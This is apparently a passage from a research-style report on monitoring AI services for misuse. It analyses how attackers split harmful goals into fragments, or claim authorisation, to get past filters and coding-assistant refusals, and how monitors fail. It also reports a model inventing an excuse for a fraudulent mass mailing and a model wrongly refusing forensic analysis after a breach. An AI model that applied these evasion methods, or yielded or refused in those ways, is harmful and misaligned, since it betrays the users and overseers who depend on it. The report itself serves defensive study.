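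On the human-written attacks, a strong guarantee can also require halting many harmless conversations. When the protected model had been told to comply, a false-refusal rate of 5% corresponded to a target of only 44.5%. Even with a false-refusal rate of 15%, 19.1% of the attacks succeeded, so a 90% target would probably have meant halting a still larger share of harmless conversations. On the GPT attacks, a false-refusal rate of 5% was enough for a target of 95% or more.

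The filter can also decide before the model writes its reply, which saves computation. In that case, an attack counted as successful if the service answered the first malicious message. At the same false-refusal rate, the attack success rates against Conf-Guard were 58% and 62% for the human-written attacks and between 2% and 12% for the automated ones.

Giving Llama Guard 3 the conversation history made it worse in nine of twelve comparisons, half of which included the newest reply. In all eight comparisons with automated attackers, history raised attack success by 15 to 38 percentage points. On human-written attacks, it changed the result by less than four points and helped in three of four comparisons, but these sets had fewer than 90 attacks each. Dilution by harmless earlier turns may explain the large increases, though the experiment didn't isolate this effect. The version tested had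 only one billion parameters, and a larger model might use the history better.

All six Conf-Guard results in the table come from scores that use only the current turn. These versions are therefore stateless filters, although the threshold applies throughout the conversation and the guarantee is about conversations. The theorem would also hold for a score that used earlier turns, but these results are not evidence that memory helps.

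### How many fragments can stay undetected

TwinGate's theorems deal directly with decomposition attacks. Sun, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who knows how the filter works and tries to keep the similarity between any two fragments at or below the plan threshold τ. In terms of angles, the trained embeddings of any two fragments must then be at least *r* = arccos τ apart. The researchers also assume that every useful fragment lies within an angle *R* of the undivided goal. A region of that size has room for only so many points that far apart, and they give this limit on the number of fragments:

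*n* ≤ (2*R*/*r*)ᵈ

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in which the fragments can vary, and the angles are in radians.

If *R* is 0.5 and τ is 0.9, *r* is about 0.451. The formula then limits an attacker to about 5 fragments in two dimensions, 2,900 in ten, and a 35-digit number in a hundred. A limit of 2,900 wouldn't stop an attacker whose plan has a dozen fragments. Sun, Li and colleagues don't give values of *R* or *d* for their trained encoder, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical limit for TwinGate.

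The formula is also slightly wrong. In the two-dimensional example, seven fragments fit, more than the formula allows, with one in the centre and six spaced evenly around the edge. The proof relies on a cap of radius *r*/2 around each fragment lying entirely inside the region, but the caps around fragments near the edge stick out. Allowing for this changes the limit to (1 + 2*R*/*r*)ᵈ, which is about 10 in two dimensions and 119,000 in ten.

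The geometry is more useful when the region is very small. If *R* is less than half of *r*, any two fragments are similar enough to pass the threshold. As with the triangle inequality behind TwinGate's training, this helps only if every fragment lies very close to the undivided goal. TwinGate missed nearly a quarter of the test goals, so evidently not all of them met this condition.

### How long an attacker must search

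The other theorem concerns the work of finding fragments that stay undetected. Suppose each earlier fragment rules out a share *g* of the texts that the attacker could use next, because they would be too similar to it. If the attacker draws usable texts at random, the expected number of tries for fragment number *i* is at least

1/(1 − *g*)ⁱ⁻¹

The number of tries per fragment grows exponentially, and Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that dividing a goal very finely becomes "computationally intractable". If *g* is 30%, the fourth fragment takes about 3 tries, the tenth about 25 and the thirtieth about 31,000. But short plans need few tries. A whole plan of ten fragments takes about 80, which an automated attacker with a copy of the encoder could make without sending anything to the service.

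The result depends heavily on *g*, which the researchers don't estimate. If each fragment ruled out 90% of the alternatives, finding the tenth would take a billion tries. The formula also understates the difficulty for an attacker without a copy of the encoder, because TwinGate also stores failed attempts, which would rule out more texts.

Multiplying the remaining shares requires the exclusions to be roughly independent. If they are independent, two fragments that each rule out 30% of the texts leave 49%. If both rule out the same 30%, they leave 70%, and if their exclusions don't overlap, they leave 40%. The search could therefore be easier or harder than calculated.

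In the job fraud, the exclusions might well overlap. Résumé requests could form one group of embeddings and interview questions another. Several earlier résumé requests would then rule out many of the same alternatives but hardly any interview questions, so the fraudster could ask for an interview answer next and succeed on the first try. TwinGate's training is meant to pull the two groups together, so the independence assumption is least plausible where that training has worked badly, which is also where a guarantee would be most useful.

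Sun, Li and colleagues apply the formula to any local search, meaning one that improves a text by small changes. But the formula was derived for random draws, so it doesn't necessarily hold for a search, which can use each failure to choose a better next attempt. Their strongest live attacker searched this way and succeeded in 18% of cases, which is better evidence of TwinGate's robustness than either theorem.

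## Reports from deployed systems

Sun, Li and colleagues tested attackers who searched carefully for wording that TwinGate would miss. Real attackers often succeed with much less effort. The best public evidence is *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), in which Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analyzed prompts that attackers had given to the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

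### The attackers' own logs

Talos found no sophisticated tricks in these logs. Attackers most often got past a refusal by claiming to own the target or to have permission to test it. Some also split risky work across several sessions and files, which Talos describes as effective.

The logs are not a representative sample. Coding tools save prompts on the user's machine, and Talos collected records that attackers had accidentally exposed online, as its researcher Nick Biasini explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos picked its cases to cover a broad range of activity. Its report gives no sampling method and no total for the logs or the attackers, so readers can't use it to calculate how common task splitting is. The sample probably overrepresents careless attackers, who may also make little effort to hide their purpose from a model, and likely misses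 those who split their tasks most skilfully.

The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, an automated hacking framework with more than a dozen agents, each of which had a narrow task and not the whole objective. Talos found almost no sign that the models had objected, which it attributes to guardrails that check each request separately. That explanation is plausible, but Talos had the attackers' files and not the providers' monitoring records, so it couldn't check whether a monitor had flagged anything in the background.

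A filter's memory could also have helped in a case that did not depend on splitting a request across messages. A model objected to an operator's plan for a mass mailing, then dropped the objection when the operator said the recipients were former users of his own site. Elsewhere in the logs, he had described the same addresses as other companies' customers. A filter with access to both statements could have detected the contradiction.

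But even a complete history doesn't always show whether security testing is authorised. Another operator left records of 64 testing sessions. Some evidence, such as a report attributed to a security company, suggested that the operator was a legitimate consultant, but other evidence, such as password attacks on a server the operator knew didn't belong to the target, suggested otherwise. Talos had the whole record and still couldn't tell whether the work was authorised, and a stateful filter would have had the same difficulty.

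An account's history can also mislead. In the logs, some attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts, which would mix their requests with those of honest employees. Others switched to an uncensored model when the first one refused, so the original provider never received the rest of the plan.

### Operations spread over many sessions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, which Pogorelec (2026) summarises in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations. It delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. One session of such an operation might look like work on a single system, and somebody would have to compare sessions to see how many targets there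 were and that credentials from one session were reused in another.

*Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (Miessler, 2026), an AI-written summary of the report, describes an espionage operation linked to Russia that had a similar structure. Separate agents worked on infrastructure, malware and phishing pages, and a stored record of failed approaches kept later sessions from repeating them. The agents could therefore use information from earlier sessions, which a filter without a memory can't do.

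Neither case shows that every request looked harmless by itself. Using a stolen password is suspicious even without any history. Anthropic also says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse", so they are poor evidence of how much misuse a stateless filter would overlook.

### How Claude rates its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that it had been running since June. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, call the method self-assessment. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about it, gives further details, including the last two of these steps:

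1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives a reason in one sentence.
4. The system hides this exchange from the user and leaves it out of the conversation's later context.
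5. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation to answer it, and the intermediate results are still in memory. Claude only has to process the instruction and generate the short assessment, which adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again, along with the safety rules.

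Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to many conversations and wrote assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. The loss counted only the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful requests. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for a correct format, correct labels and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

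On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation. The detection rate rose with model capability, from about 16% to 96% across four model sizes, presumably on a different set of conversations. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data, Claude still recognised them nearly as well, so it had evidently learned more than a list of known offences.

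### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% is the share of another classifier's flags that self-assessment also catches, though 凤凰网 treats it as the share of all violations. Suppose a service has 200 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 100 of them. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. Its recall per conversation is 39% if it misses all 100 conversations that the classifier missed, and 89% if it catches them all. The published figure is consistent with both.

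The lower end seems more likely for fragments. Claude learned its assessments from a stronger model, so it will tend to miss what that model misses, and a request that looks harmless to one capable model usually looks harmless to another. The false-positive rate has the same weakness. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment recognises would count as a false alarm, and a nurse's question would count as a success if both systems wrongly flagged it.

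The figure is still useful, because Anthropic wanted a cheap substitute for an expensive classifier, and agreement between the two is the right way to judge the substitute. Through self-assessment, Anthropic also found some things its other tools had missed, including an API customer who had made more than 100,000 requests that violated the rules on child abuse. Anthropic reported the requests to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

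### What a rating leaves for later

Self-assessment's memory covers one conversation. The nightly grouping extends that memory to an organisation, but only by combining ratings that Claude has already given. This should work well against a customer who sends thousands of openly harmful requests. It would work much less well against the job fraudster, who asks for a cover letter in one chat and an interview answer in another. If Claude rates both chats as harmless, the grouping has no flags to combine.

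A system that counts an organisation's flags also has to allow for how much the organisation uses the service. If 1% of harmless conversations are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, an organisation with 20 harmless conversations a day has a 1.7% chance of two or more false flags that day, while one with 1,000 would average ten a day. Anthropic's priority score presumably removes most of these, but neither Zhang, Xia and colleagues' summary of their results nor the news account gives a false-positive rate for high-priority flags alone.

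Another objection is that self-assessment relies on the same model the attacker has just persuaded. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate filter understands less, but an attacker who has talked the main model into cooperating hasn't also talked to the filter. In the mass-mailing case in the Talos logs, the model accepted a false claim and invented a further excuse for the operator, so an assessment immediately afterwards might well have repeated that excuse.

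Self-assessment also did poorly as a live block, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that attackers learn from a block which wording failed, so they can try another. Anthropic therefore uses the ratings in the background, where attackers can't tell that Claude has flagged them, but they have already received the answers by the time anyone reviews the flag.

### Summaries of summaries

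Another Anthropic method keeps more of each conversation than a rating. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025, after the company had begun to let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. In their example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the overall pattern of use shows which it is.

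A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm category and cites particular interactions as evidence. A reviewer reads the report and, if it looks suspicious, checks those interactions and a random sample of others.

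This design addresses the weakness of combining ratings, because a summary can preserve a fact that isn't suspicious yet. If the summaries of the fraudster's chats mention a résumé for "Anna" and another for "Boris", the second model can connect them. But the first model writes each summary without access to the other chats. It could reasonably write "helped with a résumé" and omit the name, leaving the second model nothing to connect. The suspicion buffer that Brown and colleagues tested keeps the original wording, but it selects requests by how harmful they look, so it can miss requests that look harmless on their own.

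Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Reports on a user's overall activity were harder to check. Reviewers went back to the original prompts only if they agreed that the report looked suspicious, so they could find false alarms this way but not attackers whose reports looked innocent.

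The method has one clear advantage over a classifier with a fixed list of offences. The model is instructed to flag anything overtly harmful, even if it isn't listed, and the monitor flagged attempts to buy explosives ingredients, an offence Anthropic hadn't thought to list.

Clio, an Anthropic tool from 2024, analyzes conversations from many users. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes how it extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges, and then groups similar conversations by theme. This can reveal a campaign in which many accounts do much the same thing. Clio is less suited to detecting a plan whose parts differ in subject, since it would probably group the fraudster's cover letter with thousands of honest ones and put the database question in a different group. Sumers and colleagues present the two tools as complementary,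 with Clio for broad patterns and summaries for a close look at one user.

### How long to keep a conversation

All these methods of comparing conversations need stored data, which many business customers don't want a provider to have. Some had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider analyses each request and then discards it. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is a jailbreak in which an attacker tries hundreds of minor rewordings of the same request until the model complies.

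Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Thirty days is far longer than the period TwinGate's store covered in tests, and easily long enough for a monitor to connect a cover letter on Monday with interview answers on Thursday. A monitor might not be able to connect the application with the help the fraudster needs several months into the job, unless the earlier requests had already been flagged.

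Privacy rules also prevent Anthropic's employees from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. This protection is reasonable, but it means that people mostly see conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

Stored transcripts also make it possible to check for misuse after a monitor has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message in the affected chats. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.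 The check relied on Sonnet to recognise harmful content, so it might have missed a plan split into innocent-looking questions.

### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 as a compromise for customers who object to retention, and released it as a public beta in November. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*.

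The customer stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and flag signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. According to Pogorelec, each flag in the beta is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team then investigates. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data don't leave the provider's systems.

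This works well for a bank when an employee misuses the model or someone steals a password. The bank wants to catch the attacker, and its staff can check whether a suspicious project was authorised, which Talos couldn't do for the operator with 64 sessions. It works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because the flags would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic restricts the programme to eligible organisations, which should reduce this risk, and the safeguards that screen individual requests remain in place.

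Keeping each customer's data separate also limits how widely the monitor can search. To detect a plan spread over several customers' accounts, it would have to compare their stores, and Anthropic's description doesn't include such a comparison. The description also doesn't include the length of the rolling window. If the window is short, harmless requests can push fragments of a plan out of it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer who takes over the flags must also find people to review them. A bank with a large security team can do this, but a smaller company might leave the flags unread. The monitor would detect attacks, but nobody would stop them.

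### Missed attacks and false alarms

A company can describe only the attacks it has found. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted, so it includes no cases in which the attacker finished undisturbed. A longer list of cases could mean that misuse had grown, detection had improved, or the company had decided to publish more.

Evidence from outside the company could help to estimate the missing number. For example, if Talos had found the logs of 50 attackers and learned that providers had already closed the accounts of 20, that would suggest a recall of 40% per attacker. The true figure would probably be lower, because people careless enough to expose their logs are also easier for a provider to catch. Talos does not publish how many attackers' logs it found or how many of those attackers had already lost their accounts.

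Companies also have a good reason to withhold details of how users get around their safeguards, since publishing them could help other attackers. When Anthropic shared grouped usage data with outside researchers, it redacted such descriptions. It redacted or removed 1.9% of the groups it reviewed for Stanford, covering 4.28% of conversations, and 3.33% of those it reviewed for Oxford, covering 3.85%. Outsiders would need the withheld details to judge which attacks the safeguards miss.

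False alarms are almost as hard for outsiders to count. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which the service switches to a less capable model, by about 85%. That could mean a fall from 10% of biology questions, which would have been a serious nuisance for biologists, to 1.5%, or from a hardly noticeable 0.1% to 0.015%.

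Users occasionally make a wrong refusal public. During the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main language model refused to analyse forensic data about the attack, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Most people whose harmless request is refused have no reason to report it and rephrase it or give up. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers' own reviewers will learn which flags were wrong, but each customer will have only its own figures.

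Independent researchers could measure both numbers if they were able to send known attacks and known harmless traffic through a company's monitor. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study of publicly available safety filters, recommends much closer study of monitoring systems, but its authors had no access to the leading companies' systems.
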